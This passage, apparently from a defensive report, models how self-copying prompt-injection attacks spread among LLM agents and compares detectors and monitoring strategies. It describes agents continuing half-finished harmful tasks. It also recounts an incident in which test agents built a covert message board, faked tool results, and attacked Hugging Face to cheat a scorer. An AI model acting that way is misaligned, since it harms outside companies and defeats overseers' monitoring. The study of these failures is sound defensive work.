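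*AgentWorm* reached a similar result with a simpler tool. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system discarded at the end of each session. Changes to the configuration file disappeared with the sandbox, and the attack's success rate fell to zero on all four models tested. But that attack spreads from a rule saved in the file. Zha and Wang's attack still passed between agents that couldn't write files, so a sandbox may only limit an infection to one session. Sandboxes are also rarely used, and none of 50 GitHub configurations from active installations or users' backups had one switched on.

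A firm needs to handle its backups as carefully as its live files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how a firm could delete the original email but leave the attack in its agents' memory, or restore an agent from a backup made after the infection. In both cases, an agent that still carries the attack can infect other agents that the firm has already rebuilt.

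The order of cleaning matters too. If a firm cleans half its infected agents at a time, the first half goes back to work among agents that are still infected and can reinfect it. The building firm could avoid this by stopping all four of its office agents, cleaning their files and shared folders, and restarting them together. Nobody can do that for 40,000 agents with thousands of different owners.

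## Which agents and channels must be watched?

The thresholds for filtering and removal assume that every message passes through a monitor, but a firm may check its agents' inboxes and not the folder where they share drafts. The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* travelled only in files that people exchanged, so a monitor on messages between agents would have missed it.

Coverage, *c*, is the share of transmissions that pass a monitor at all. A filter stops a copy only if the copy passes the monitor and the monitor flags it, which happens with probability *c* × *d*. That gives

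*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *c* × *d*),

which is below 1 when

*c* × *d* > 1 − 1/*R*₀.

If *R*₀ is 3, *c* × *d* must exceed two-thirds to stop the spread. A detector that catches 80% of the attacks it checks must check more than 83% of transmissions. A 60% detector can't stop the spread even if it checks every transmission. The table gives *R* for this office.

| Coverage | *d* = 0.6 | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.95 | *d* = 1 |
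|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.38 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 1.92 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 1.2 |

At 60% coverage even a perfect detector fails, because the unwatched transmissions have a reproduction number of 1.2 on their own.

Firms are likely to overestimate their coverage because they count only the channels they know about. Suppose the monitor sees 95% of the traffic on those channels, but a fifth of transmissions go through a forgotten shared folder. True coverage is then 76%, and the 80% detector leaves *R* at about 1.2.

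Removing an agent at its first alarm allows larger gaps in coverage, because an alarm on a watched channel also stops the agent from using unwatched ones. This works as long as the monitor sees some of what every agent sends. With one reader per message and a take rate of 0.3, coverage times detection rate (*c* × *d*) needs to exceed only 23%, so 29% coverage is enough for the 80% detector.

This advantage shrinks if some agents are unwatched. In the running example, a watched agent infects about 0.08 others before the firm removes it. An unwatched agent infects three if it writes once to each of its ten colleagues, and eventually all ten if it keeps writing. To keep *R* below 1, the firm can leave about 32% of its agents unwatched if they write to each colleague once, but only about 9% if they keep writing.

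### Why well-connected agents dominate

An office might have 90 agents with two links each and ten agents, the hubs, with 20 each, for an average of 3.8. The links connect agents at random, and messages can pass both ways along them. An attack travels along links, so it is more likely to reach an agent that has more of them. The hubs make up only 10% of the agents but hold 200 of the office's 380 link ends, so a random link leads to a hub 53% of the time.

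An attack that reaches a hub has 19 onward links to use, not counting the one it arrived by. At an ordinary agent it has one. The mean number of onward links is therefore

0.526 × 19 + 0.474 × 1 ≈ 10.5.

For any mix of agents, it is

(⟨*k*²⟩ − ⟨*k*⟩)/⟨*k*⟩,

where *k* is an agent's number of links and the angle brackets denote an average over all agents. The attack can grow once its chance of crossing a link exceeds 1 divided by this number, as *Exact solutions of epidemic models on networks* derives for diseases. With one exposure per link and no monitor, that chance is simply the take rate. The critical take rate in this office is about 10%. If every agent had the average 3.8 links, there would be 2.8 onward links and the critical take rate would be 36%.

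At the usual take rate of 0.3, an outbreak in the even office would die out without any filter. In the office with hubs, *R*₀ is 3.1, so a filter on every message would have to catch 68% of attacks to stop an outbreak.

Strictly, the formula applies to a large population. In an office of 100, random wiring would give each of the ten hubs about ten links to other hubs, but there are only nine others. The figures better fit an organisation of thousands with the same mix.

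They also assume that every infected agent stays active for the same length of time, which isn't true when a firm removes some within minutes and others after days. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* found that this variation doesn't change the threshold, but the simpler model gets the probability of a large outbreak wrong because it ignores the variation.

### Monitors at random and monitors on hubs

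Suppose the firm can put 80% filters on only some agents, and each filter checks everything its agent sends or receives. The next table gives *R* for the office with hubs, at a take rate of 0.3.

| Agents with a filter | Share of all agents | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.1 |
| Chosen at random | 10% | 2.8 |
| Chosen at random | 50% | 1.6 |
| Chosen at random | 73% | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.63 |
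| Every ordinary agent but no hubs | 90% | 3.0 |
| Seven in ten hubs | 7% | 1.2 |
| Eight in ten hubs | 8% | 0.91 |
| Every hub | 10% | 0.63 |

Filters on the hubs work almost exactly as well as filters on every agent, because they check about 98% of the transmissions in an outbreak, even though they cover only 78% of the links. Filters on the other 90% of agents achieve almost nothing, because the attack can keep passing from hub to hub. If the hubs wrote only to ordinary agents, those filters would check every transmission.

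Research on immunisation supports the same conclusion. An immunised person resembles an agent behind a perfect filter. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied scale-free networks, in which most nodes have few links and a few have very many. Immunising people at random failed to prevent major outbreaks, even when an unrealistically large share of people were immunised, but immunising the best-connected people made the network much less vulnerable. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* describes simulations in which immunising the best-connected 16% or so was enough to end the infection.

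*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) explains that networks with the most unequal numbers of links have no epidemic threshold, so even a barely contagious disease can spread. This holds only in an infinitely large network, where the mean number of onward links can grow without limit. An office is finite, so it always has some threshold, though a few very busy agents can make it very low.

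An alternative to watching the hubs is to cut some of their links. *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) gives an example in which the number of partners follows a scale-free pattern. A cutoff at around 100 partners affected only 1.3% of the population but raised the critical chance of transmission from zero to 52%. In the office, reducing each hub from 20 links to eight would raise the critical take rate from 10% to 35%, nearly as high as if all agents had the same number of links.

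Which agents are watched matters less when there are limits on how much each agent can send. *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity* models a disease in which every infected node is equally infectious, however many links it has. On a random network, immunising 35% of nodes at random ended the outbreak, compared with 23% when the best-connected nodes were immunised first. Well-connected nodes still catch the disease more often in this model, but they don't pass it on more often than other infected nodes. Capping every agent at the same number of messages a day brings a firm's network closer to this case.

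A firm can often find its hubs by counting messages in its logs. Epidemiologists rarely have such records, and *The structure and function of complex networks* notes that the best-connected people can be hard to identify. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* describes one solution, which is to pick people at random and immunise a random contact of each. In the office with hubs, a random agent has a 10% chance of being a hub, while a random contact of a random agent has a 53% chance. The same method could help a firm whose agents run on many separate systems with no common log.

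A case from *BlindGuard* (2025), a defence that flags suspicious agents in a team, shows how much a central position can matter. One agent was linked to all the others, which had no links among themselves. The defence missed the outer agent that carried the attack and wrongly flagged the healthy agent in the centre. This mistake still contained the attack, which reached the centre but could go no further. However, isolating the centre of such a team also cuts the other agents off from one another. In randomly linked teams, an early mistake could let the attack spread along several paths.

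### Channels that nobody planned

A hub can be a channel as well as an agent. A shared folder that 20 agents read and write links all of them, but a firm that maps only direct messages between agents will miss it.

Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab looked for such links where agents were supposed to work alone. They examined 14 deployments of public tests for AI agents, covering tasks such as coding, browsing and operating a phone. Developers run many attempts at these tests in parallel, usually each in its own container, a partly sealed-off environment on a shared machine.

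In one deployment, researchers ran mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, with its default settings. They started a small server in one container and used another container to read three freshly generated markers from it. The markers arrived intact because both containers had joined the same default network, even though they shared no folder. When the researchers switched off networking for the receiving container, the transfer failed, but the container could still run its own commands.

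Other deployments separated agents differently. A tool called Harbor gave each project its own network, and the same kind of transfer timed out. In tests built on WebArena, a set of imitation websites, agents in separate browsers could still share accounts and a database, so one agent could leave text there for another that ran hours later. The scoring stage of SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, reused one workspace for repeated attempts at a task, so one attempt could overwrite another's files.

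The audit shows that channels exist but doesn't show that agents use them. In the container test, the researchers gave the receiver the sender's address and used no language model. A firm can still copy the method with little effort by placing a harmless marker in one agent's workspace and checking which other agents can read it, both immediately and after a restart. If an agent can unexpectedly read the marker, the firm can monitor or cut the link between the two agents.

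### What happens when unfinished work arrives

An unplanned channel is dangerous only if agents act on what comes through it. Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of half-finished harmful tasks, and found that agents that rarely start a harmful action often continue one handed to them. The only new instruction the agents received with the unfinished work was the word "Continue". The table gives the share of cases in which each model took the harmful action.

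| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Harmful work under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

GLM-5.3-Flash refused or failed to act on nine in ten direct requests, but it completed the same action in eight of 20 cases when the work was already half done.

In a further experiment, the researchers cut the history short, keeping roughly a quarter, half or three-quarters of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then did no harm, but it never completed the task safely and mostly stalled or left it unresolved. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in six of 60 cases. All six were among the 22 histories that ended with a complete tool call (a fully specified action), and none were among the 38 that broke off in the middle of reasoning or other text. A monitor with limited capacity might therefore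 start with handovers that include an action ready to run. The researchers didn't vary the ending independently of the content, so the evidence for this approach is tentative.

Each model attempted each scenario only once per condition, so the percentages are rough. A model that did no harm in 20 ordinary tasks could still have a true rate of harm as high as 14%. The harmful histories came from a Qwen model with weakened refusals, and the test presented them as the agent's own past work, which might influence an agent more than a message from an unfamiliar sender would.

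Even a very low rate of spontaneous harm matters when there are many agents. If an agent starts something harmful in one task out of 10,000, a developer that runs 20,000 tasks has an 86% chance of this happening at least once. Whether the harm then spreads depends on which other agents can read what that agent writes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an unplanned channel helped agents attack a real company. To test how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. All could install software from a shared package store, and some discovered they could create folders there and use the folder names as messages.

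METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting board in about five days. METR, which evaluates AI models, ran the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mainly hoped to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

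In this incident, agents coordinated by writing their own messages, and they joined in because they expected the work to help them and their peers. Nobody planted a text that made each reader reproduce it, so the incident can't be used to estimate a take rate or a reproduction number. It does show what can happen on a channel that nobody monitors.

The board was a hub that any agent with access to the package store could find. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server and another posted a working copy of the method. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

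Some agents were hubs too. While it was active, one coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Removing it would probably not have prevented the attack, because other agents led it. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once for unknown reasons, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply afterwards, but because so many other agents stopped at the same time, we can't tell from the drop whether losing the coordinators alone would have been enough.

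Closing a channel stopped the agents only briefly. OpenAI wiped an earlier board in the same package store when it rebuilt the store on 6 July, but by 8 July agents had started again, using folder names instead of files. They also exchanged some data through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages in the store, so monitoring that board would have covered nearly all of that traffic, at least until agents had a reason to move to another channel.

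OpenAI's report describes a large gap in its monitoring. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it used them mainly on internal coding work, not on research runs like these. In response, it aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but it reached that conclusion afterward, knowing what to look for.

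The response to alarms failed as well as the coverage. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the pace of the board's first three hours, agents would still post about 400 messages in that hour.

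Unlike monitoring a list of channels, monitoring what agents do can reveal a channel that nobody knew about. Agents that found the board wrote about it excitedly in their reasoning, where a monitor could have read it. But this method depends on accurate records. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the result of a tool call. All were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set up the deception were still visible. OpenAI, however, reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and a firm that relies on this kind of monitoring should record tool calls somewhere its agents can't reach.

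## How well have detectors done in experiments?

The containment formulas take the detection rate *d* as given. To use them, a firm needs to know how often a detector catches a message or agent that carries a self-copying attack, and how often it flags a harmless one. Researchers have built many detectors for teams of agents, but most of their tests use attacks that don't copy themselves. In the usual test, a few agents discuss a quiz question, experimenters set up some of them to argue for a wrong answer, and the detector has to find these attackers. The wrong answer can spread if other agents believe it and repeat it, but nothing instructs them to pass it on.

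### Reading the messages

Virtual Donkey is an exception because its designers tested it on a real propagating attack. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built it in 2024 to catch their own email worm, Morris II. The worm's text reappears in an infected assistant's replies, so Virtual Donkey compares the model's input with its output and raises an alarm when they are too similar.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises the results of a test on 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five emails the assistant generated compromised a new assistant, so an infected assistant would have to write to more than five others for the worm to grow. The detector, Virtual Donkey, caught every malicious message and flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones.

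At a detection rate of 100%, a filter would stop the worm at once, but that rate applies only to attacks like those in the test. Virtual Donkey compares wording, so it should do less well against attacks that agents rephrase. It could also miss attacks that spread after a delay. If an assistant writes an attack from its memory into a new document, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a detector that compares the document only with that day's request would find little overlap. It would need to compare the document with the memory file too.

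Guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, are a more general way to read content. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with its own defence on randomly linked teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. Averaged over five kinds of attack, the share of agents compromised after three rounds of discussion was 42% with no defence, 37% with LlamaGuard, 32% with WildGuard, 28% with ThinkGuard and 21% with Qwen3Guard.

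The weaker results are unsurprising, because a wrong answer to a quiz question isn't unsafe in itself. The guard models differed most on tool attacks, in which an agent receives a manipulated result from one of its tools. LlamaGuard lowered attack success from 48% to 46%, while Qwen3Guard lowered it to 20%.

### Comparing the agents in a team

A guard model judges each message or reply separately. Other detectors treat the team as a network, with agents as nodes and messages as links, and look for agents that stand out. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector of this kind that later researchers have used as a baseline.

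After each round of discussion, G-Safeguard converts every agent's replies, and the messages between each pair of agents, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. A graph neural network, a model for linked data, adjusts each agent's numbers using those of the agents that write to it, then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. If G-Safeguard flags an agent, it stops that agent's messages from reaching the other agents in the next round, but the agent keeps running with the same memory.

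Wang and colleagues trained the detector on labelled conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents. They tested it on teams running GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, which are all old models now. They linked the agents in chains, trees, stars and random networks, and attacked them with false arguments, manipulated tool results and poisoned memories.

The measure of attack success counts every agent that behaves maliciously or answers wrongly, so it includes ordinary mistakes. On a common-sense quiz, 24% of DeepSeek-V3 agents in the random network counted as attacked before exchanging any messages. After three rounds, the figure was 76% without the detector and 32% with it. The detector prevented about five-sixths of the increase, so the 32% alone makes it look less effective than it was.

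G-Safeguard made tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku agents more successful in all four kinds of network. In the random network, for example, the success rate rose from 17.5% without the detector to 24% with it. This may be because the detector also cut off honest agents, so their corrections no longer reached the others.

Wang and colleagues also ran larger networks with a detector they had trained on teams of only eight. The table shows the percentage of agents misled after each of the three rounds.

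| Agents | No detector | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7, 19, 26 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 35 | 10, 24, 27 | 2, 3, 3 |
| 50 | 7, 15, 23 | 0, 0, 3.5 |
| 65 | 33, 45, 51 | 8, 10, 12 |
| 80 | 5, 18, 23 | 1, 2.5, 2 |

These figures come closer to showing an outbreak than anything in the smaller tests, and the detector clearly slowed the spread. But we can't calculate a reproduction number from them, because the attackers kept arguing in every round until the detector cut them off. An agent misled in the third round may have believed an original attacker or another misled agent. In the network of 65 agents, the number misled still grew by about one per round with the detector running, and that growth hadn't slowed by the end.

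Wang and colleagues report that the detector recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy in one set of tests. If accuracy means the share of agents labelled correctly, a detector can score well and still miss many attackers. In a team of eight with two attackers, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 75%.

Separate detection and false alarm rates come from later tests by a rival team. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran G-Safeguard on teams of GPT-OSS-20B agents against attacks that look like ordinary messages. When the agents took turns in fixed rounds, G-Safeguard caught 78–82% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 20–26% of healthy ones.

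Agents in an office don't take turns, and G-Safeguard did much worse when each agent worked at its own pace. It caught 49–55% of compromised agents and flagged 45–50% of healthy ones, which is barely better than guessing. The detector relies on agents' messages lining up in rounds, and they don't when some agents are busy and others idle. Most of these rates also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. So when the average detection rate was 80%, G-Safeguard caught nearly every compromised agent in some runs and missed at least half in others.

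G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of attacks to learn from, which a firm won't have for a new kind of attack. *BlindGuard* avoids this problem by training on normal conversations and deliberately corrupted versions of them. It uses information about each agent, its neighbours and the whole network to find agents that look unusual, then isolates them.

This flexibility makes BlindGuard less accurate. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it caught 59–63% of compromised agents and flagged 30–35% of healthy ones when agents worked in fixed rounds. When agents worked at their own pace, it caught 37–42% and flagged 52–56%, so it was more likely to cut off a healthy agent than a compromised one. BlindGuard's designers tested it only in simulated teams and recommend using it alongside preventive measures.

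### A graph detector at work on five agents

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, built a monitor called Backward Propagation Detection (BPD), which needs no training and is simple enough to work through by hand. BPD works backwards from the team's final answer, using who agreed with whom to measure how much each agent contributed to it.

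Suppose five agents compare two suppliers. Four initially favour the cheaper one, and the fifth is an attacker that argues for the more expensive one. Each agent sends its view to the other four, then all five vote.

1. BPD gives each agent a final score of +1 if its vote matches the team's decision and −1 if it doesn't.
2. A separate language model scores every message. The score is +1 if the recipient ended up agreeing with it, −1 if the recipient disagreed, and 0 if it made little difference.
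3. BPD multiplies each message's score by the recipient's final score. The average over an agent's four messages is its earlier score.
4. An agent's overall score is the average of its earlier and final scores.
5. BPD calculates how far each agent's overall score is from those of the other four, on average. If this deviation is 1.5 or more, it flags the agent and deletes the messages that the agent sent.

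If the attacker convinces nobody, the team chooses the cheaper supplier. The four honest agents get final scores of +1 and the attacker gets −1. All four recipients reject the attacker's message, so the attacker's earlier score is also −1. The honest agents' earlier scores are +1, because they agree with one another and the attacker's disagreement counts in their favour (−1 × −1 = +1). The attacker's overall score is −1 and everyone else's is +1, so the attacker's deviation is 2 and each honest agent's is 0.5. BPD flags only the attacker.

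The next table repeats the calculation for attacks that convince more of the agents.

| Agents convinced | Team's decision | Attacker's deviation | Highest deviation of any other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cheaper supplier | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | cheaper supplier | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| 2 | dearer supplier | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | dearer supplier | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | dearer supplier | 1.0 | 0.25 |

BPD still catches the attacker after it has changed the outcome of the vote, which a simple search for dissenters would not do. But once the attacker has convinced three agents, BPD misses it, and the one honest agent that held out looks as suspicious as the attacker. BPD never flags the convinced agents, although in a propagating attack they would also spread the attack.

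More discussion makes detection harder in this example. If two convinced agents also argue for the more expensive supplier in a second round of messages, the attacker's deviation falls from 1.5 to 1.33, and BPD misses the attacker.

The tested version was slightly more elaborate, with five agents that answered, commented on each other's answers and then answered again. A second version added two advisers. On multiple-choice questions, with GPT-4o agents, BPD identified attackers with 91% accuracy in the first version and 93% in the second, compared with 88% for G-Safeguard in both. When the attacker imitated the other agents' answers with small changes in meaning, BPD's accuracy was 94–95% and G-Safeguard's was 81–83%. When attackers knew how the scoring worked and adapted to it, BPD's accuracy fell to 81–82%.

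BPD also made the team's answers more accurate. In the version without advisers, the team was right 88% of the time when there was no attack. Under attack, it was right 76% of the time without the monitor and 85% with it. The monitor added about 9% to the running time.

The results depend heavily on the flagging threshold. Wu and colleagues found that BPD detected 96% of attackers at a threshold of 1.3 but only 47% at 1.7. At 1.3 it also deleted more useful messages, and the agents' answers were slightly worse than at 1.5. The paper doesn't convert these deletions into a false-alarm rate, so we can't say how many healthy agents a firm would lose at each setting.

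BPD can't start until the team has given its final answer, and by then every agent has read the attacker's messages. A team taking a quiz can answer again without those messages, but an agent doing office work may already have paid the wrong supplier.

### Separating the attacker from the agents it infected

BPD looks for the original attackers, but a firm also has to deal with the agents those attackers have infected. *INFA-Guard* replaces agents that it identifies as attackers. For infected agents, it gives each reply to another language model, which rewrites the reply to remove harmful or misleading content while keeping the useful parts.

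Rewriting infected agents' replies keeps those agents working and preserves the network. This makes sense when an agent has only picked up a false belief, but it is riskier against a self-copying attack, because an infected agent can be as contagious as the first one. Rewriting is a form of filtering that leaves the attack in the agent's memory, so the attack gets another chance to spread with every reply. INFA-Guard was tested on teams running GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B, against the same three families of attack as G-Safeguard.

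PropGuard, the defence by Yan and colleagues, goes further and tries to undo the spread. It works in four steps after the team has finished its discussion:

- A graph neural network gives every reply a risk score, based only on the reply's text.
- An inspector starts from the three riskiest replies and follows the links between agents and rounds. It is a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and it can also read the messages, memory and tool results behind each reply.
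- A third model decides which of the suspicious replies are harmful and whether each one came from a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself.
- PropGuard repairs the earliest harmful points, for example by cleaning a poisoned memory, and then reruns everything that depended on them.

The inspector matters because the first scores can be wrong. In one example with eight agents, all three starting points were honest agents that the attackers had misled. The inspector still traced the problem back to every attacker, though it also wrongly identified one honest agent as a source. PropGuard cleaned the attackers' memories and had that honest agent redo its reply, and the team reached the right answer.

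Yan and colleagues trained the inspector only on simulated attacks in random networks, where they knew each attack's true path, but it also worked in chains, trees and stars. Averaged over the five attacks in the random network, PropGuard reduced attack success from 42% to 10%, compared with 20% for INFA-Guard and 23% for G-Safeguard. Qwen3Guard, which reads text without analysing the network, averaged 21%, so mapping the network does not guarantee an advantage over a good content filter.

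Repair also worked better than cutting agents off. When PropGuard used the same detection but cut links instead of repairing sources, attack success on the common-sense quiz rose from 18% to 23%, and the share of tasks the agents completed correctly fell from 83% to 77%.

PropGuard comes closest to removal as the containment formulas define it, because it cleans the source of the infection as well as silencing it. But in the formulas, removal happens while the outbreak is still growing. In the experiments, PropGuard intervened after three rounds and reran the conversation. A firm can do that with a draft report, but it can't take back a payment or an email to a customer.

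### Reading the model's internal states

All these detectors work from text, so a well-disguised attack can leave them little to find. AcMAS, a detector that Xu and colleagues presented in July 2026, instead reads the agent's activations, which are the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes.

AcMAS takes the activations from the model's last layer at the end of each reply and measures their cosine distance from the average for replies that the operator knows to be normal. This distance is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. AcMAS flags the agent if the distance exceeds a limit, which is 0.12 by default. The check takes about three milliseconds, so it can run on every reply.

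After an alarm, AcMAS pushes the activations back towards the normal average and has the agent write the reply again. It doesn't change the agent's memory. Like INFA-Guard, it acts as a filter that rewrites messages instead of blocking them.

The main tests used GPT-OSS-20B agents and the same types of attack as before, but with the messages disguised as normal ones. AcMAS caught 92–95% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4–7% of healthy ones, whether or not the agents took turns. It reduced attack success from 85–91% to 2–5%. With G-Safeguard, attack success was 6–19%, and with BlindGuard it was 15–33%. AcMAS's accuracy stayed above 97% on three other open models and in teams of 8 to 80 agents.

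Correcting replies explains part of the advantage. Xu and colleagues tested a version of AcMAS that kept its detector but isolated the agents it flagged, on a quiz whose questions needed several specialised agents in turn. This version detected just as many, but attack success rose from 5% to 15%. Isolating an agent that the others depend on can also stop the work altogether, and the share of tasks the agents finished fell from 98% to 68%.

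The detector has to learn what normal looks like for each kind of work. When the researchers set it up on the common-sense quiz and moved it to tasks that used tools, it flagged every healthy agent. Adding 100 normal examples of the new work to the original 100 didn't help, and it took 300 to bring the false-alarm rate down to 7%. The researchers say starting over with 50 to 100 examples of the new work would be enough. A firm could do this if it noticed that the work had changed.

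When agents take turns, AcMAS also updates its baseline for what counts as normal as it runs, using the replies it classified as healthy. An attacker might exploit this by changing an agent's behaviour gradually, as in the control-chart experiment by Helm and colleagues. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and leave it for later work.

A firm can use detectors that read internal states only on models whose internals it can access, which rules out most commercial ones. *DriftNet* (2026), which presents a detector that works from agents' logs instead, warns that near-perfect scores from internal-state detectors can come from accidental differences, such as format, between the attack examples and the harmless ones. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that compares successful and failed injections separately against the same 1,000 harmless examples, which share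 the attacks' templates.

Separating successful from failed injections is important for containment, because an agent that reads a malicious message and ignores it is still healthy. If the firm removes that agent, it loses a working agent without slowing the outbreak. For blocking messages, however, the firm needs a detector that reacts to any malicious text, whether or not the injection would succeed.

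### How the results compare

The table summarizes the results, with a dash where there is no comparable figure. The two columns for attack success come from separate experiments, so figures can be compared within a column but not between the two. The first column is from Xu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-OSS-20B agents, and the second is from Yan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o-mini agents in random networks.

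| Detector | One check covers | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attack success left (85–91% with no detector) | Attack success left (42% with no detector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Donkey | one email | 100% | 1.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard | one message or reply | – | – | – | 21% |
| G-Safeguard, fixed rounds | one agent, one round | 78–82% | 20–26% | 6–19% | 23% |
| G-Safeguard, no rounds | one agent, one step | 49–55% | 45–50% | – | – |
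| BlindGuard, fixed rounds | one agent, one round | 59–63% | 30–35% | 15–33% | – |
| BlindGuard, no rounds | one agent, one step | 37–42% | 52–56% | – | – |
| BPD | one whole discussion | 91–93% (accuracy) | – | – | – |
| INFA-Guard | one agent, one round | – | – | – | 20% |
| PropGuard | one whole discussion | – | – | – | 10% |
| AcMAS | one reply | 92–95% | 4–7% | 2–5% | – |

The researchers who ran each comparison also designed the detector that did best in it, and small differences in set-up can change the results a lot. On tool attacks against GPT-4o-mini agents in a random network, Wang and colleagues measured 3% attack success with G-Safeguard, while Yan and colleagues measured 25%. On the common-sense quiz the two teams measured nearly the same rate, 29% and 27%, so the gap on tool attacks probably comes from how each team built the attack.

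Only some of these experiments measure spread. Wang and colleagues counted misled agents after every round, and Yan and colleagues counted them after three. BPD's results report how well it found attackers and got the right answer. The detection rates for Virtual Donkey and AcMAS come from sorting harmful from harmless examples, so they don't show how an outbreak would develop with the detector running.

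Virtual Donkey and AcMAS come closest to providing the per-check rates used in the formulas. Virtual Donkey reports rates for only one real self-copying attack. AcMAS covers several attacks, but none of them instructs agents to copy it. Neither paper reports a measured reproduction number with its detection rate.

According to the formulas, removing agents at the first alarm stops an outbreak in the running example if the detection rate is above 23%. Every detection rate in the table exceeds this threshold, even BlindGuard's 37%. But a coin toss would exceed it too, and would stop the outbreak by removing half of all agents after every message. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate.

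The timing of the check matters just as much. G-Safeguard reaches its verdict at the end of a round, after the other agents have read the message. An infected agent that reaches *b* readers per round then infects *ab* of them in each round, where *a* is the take rate, and stays active for 1/*d* rounds on average. That gives

*R* = *ab*/*d*.

With a take rate of 0.3 and three readers per round, the detector has to catch more than 90% of infected agents per round to keep *R* below 1. G-Safeguard did not reach that rate in the tests by Xu and colleagues. With four readers, *R* is at least 1.2 even if the detector is perfect. AcMAS has an advantage because it can check and correct a reply before any other agent reads it.

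The networks in these tests are also too small and the runs too short to show whether a detector keeps *R* below 1. BPD's main tests used five to seven agents and PropGuard's examples used eight, so a contagious attack would run out of agents to infect within a round or two. Even the largest networks, with 80 agents, can't show this if the run lasts only three rounds. Starting from one infected agent, an outbreak with an *R* of 0.9 reaches an average of 3.4 agents after three hops, and one with an *R* of 1.2 reaches 5.4. Chance could easily hide that difference. After 30 hops in a large enough network, the first outbreak would almost certainly be over, while the second would be adding more than 200 agents per hop on average.

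## What if the detector misses the same attack every time?

The thresholds for filtering and removal assume that each check has an independent chance of catching the attack. But a monitor that misses an attack will probably miss an exact copy too.

Two detectors can both catch 90% of attacks and still perform very differently in an outbreak. Suppose a noisy detector has a 10% chance of missing any malicious message, regardless of what it missed before. A blind-spot detector faces ten equally common variants (versions of the malicious content), and it always catches nine of them and always misses the tenth. Copies of a variant tend to be as easy or hard to detect as the original.

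| Checks in a row | Chance of getting past the noisy detector | Chance of getting past the blind-spot detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

Repeated checks make the noisy detector very reliable but don't help the blind-spot detector, because every attack that gets past its first check is the variant it can't detect.

A firm can't tell from the overall detection rate which kind of detector it has. It could find out by testing the detector on ten slightly different copies of each of ten attacks and recording the results separately for each attack. The noisy detector would catch about nine copies of every attack, while the blind-spot detector would catch every copy of nine attacks and none of the tenth.

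### The least visible variant sets the threshold

The two detectors are equally good against a one-off attack, since each lets through one attempt in ten, but they differ when the attack spreads. In the running example, a filter with the noisy detector lowers *R* from 3 to 0.3 for every variant. With the blind-spot detector, nine of the ten variants can't spread, but the tenth still has an *R* of 3, as if there were no filter.

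Each time the hidden variant infects an agent, it has a 97% chance of starting a large outbreak. If ten agents catch randomly chosen variants from outside, the chance of at least one large outbreak is 64%.

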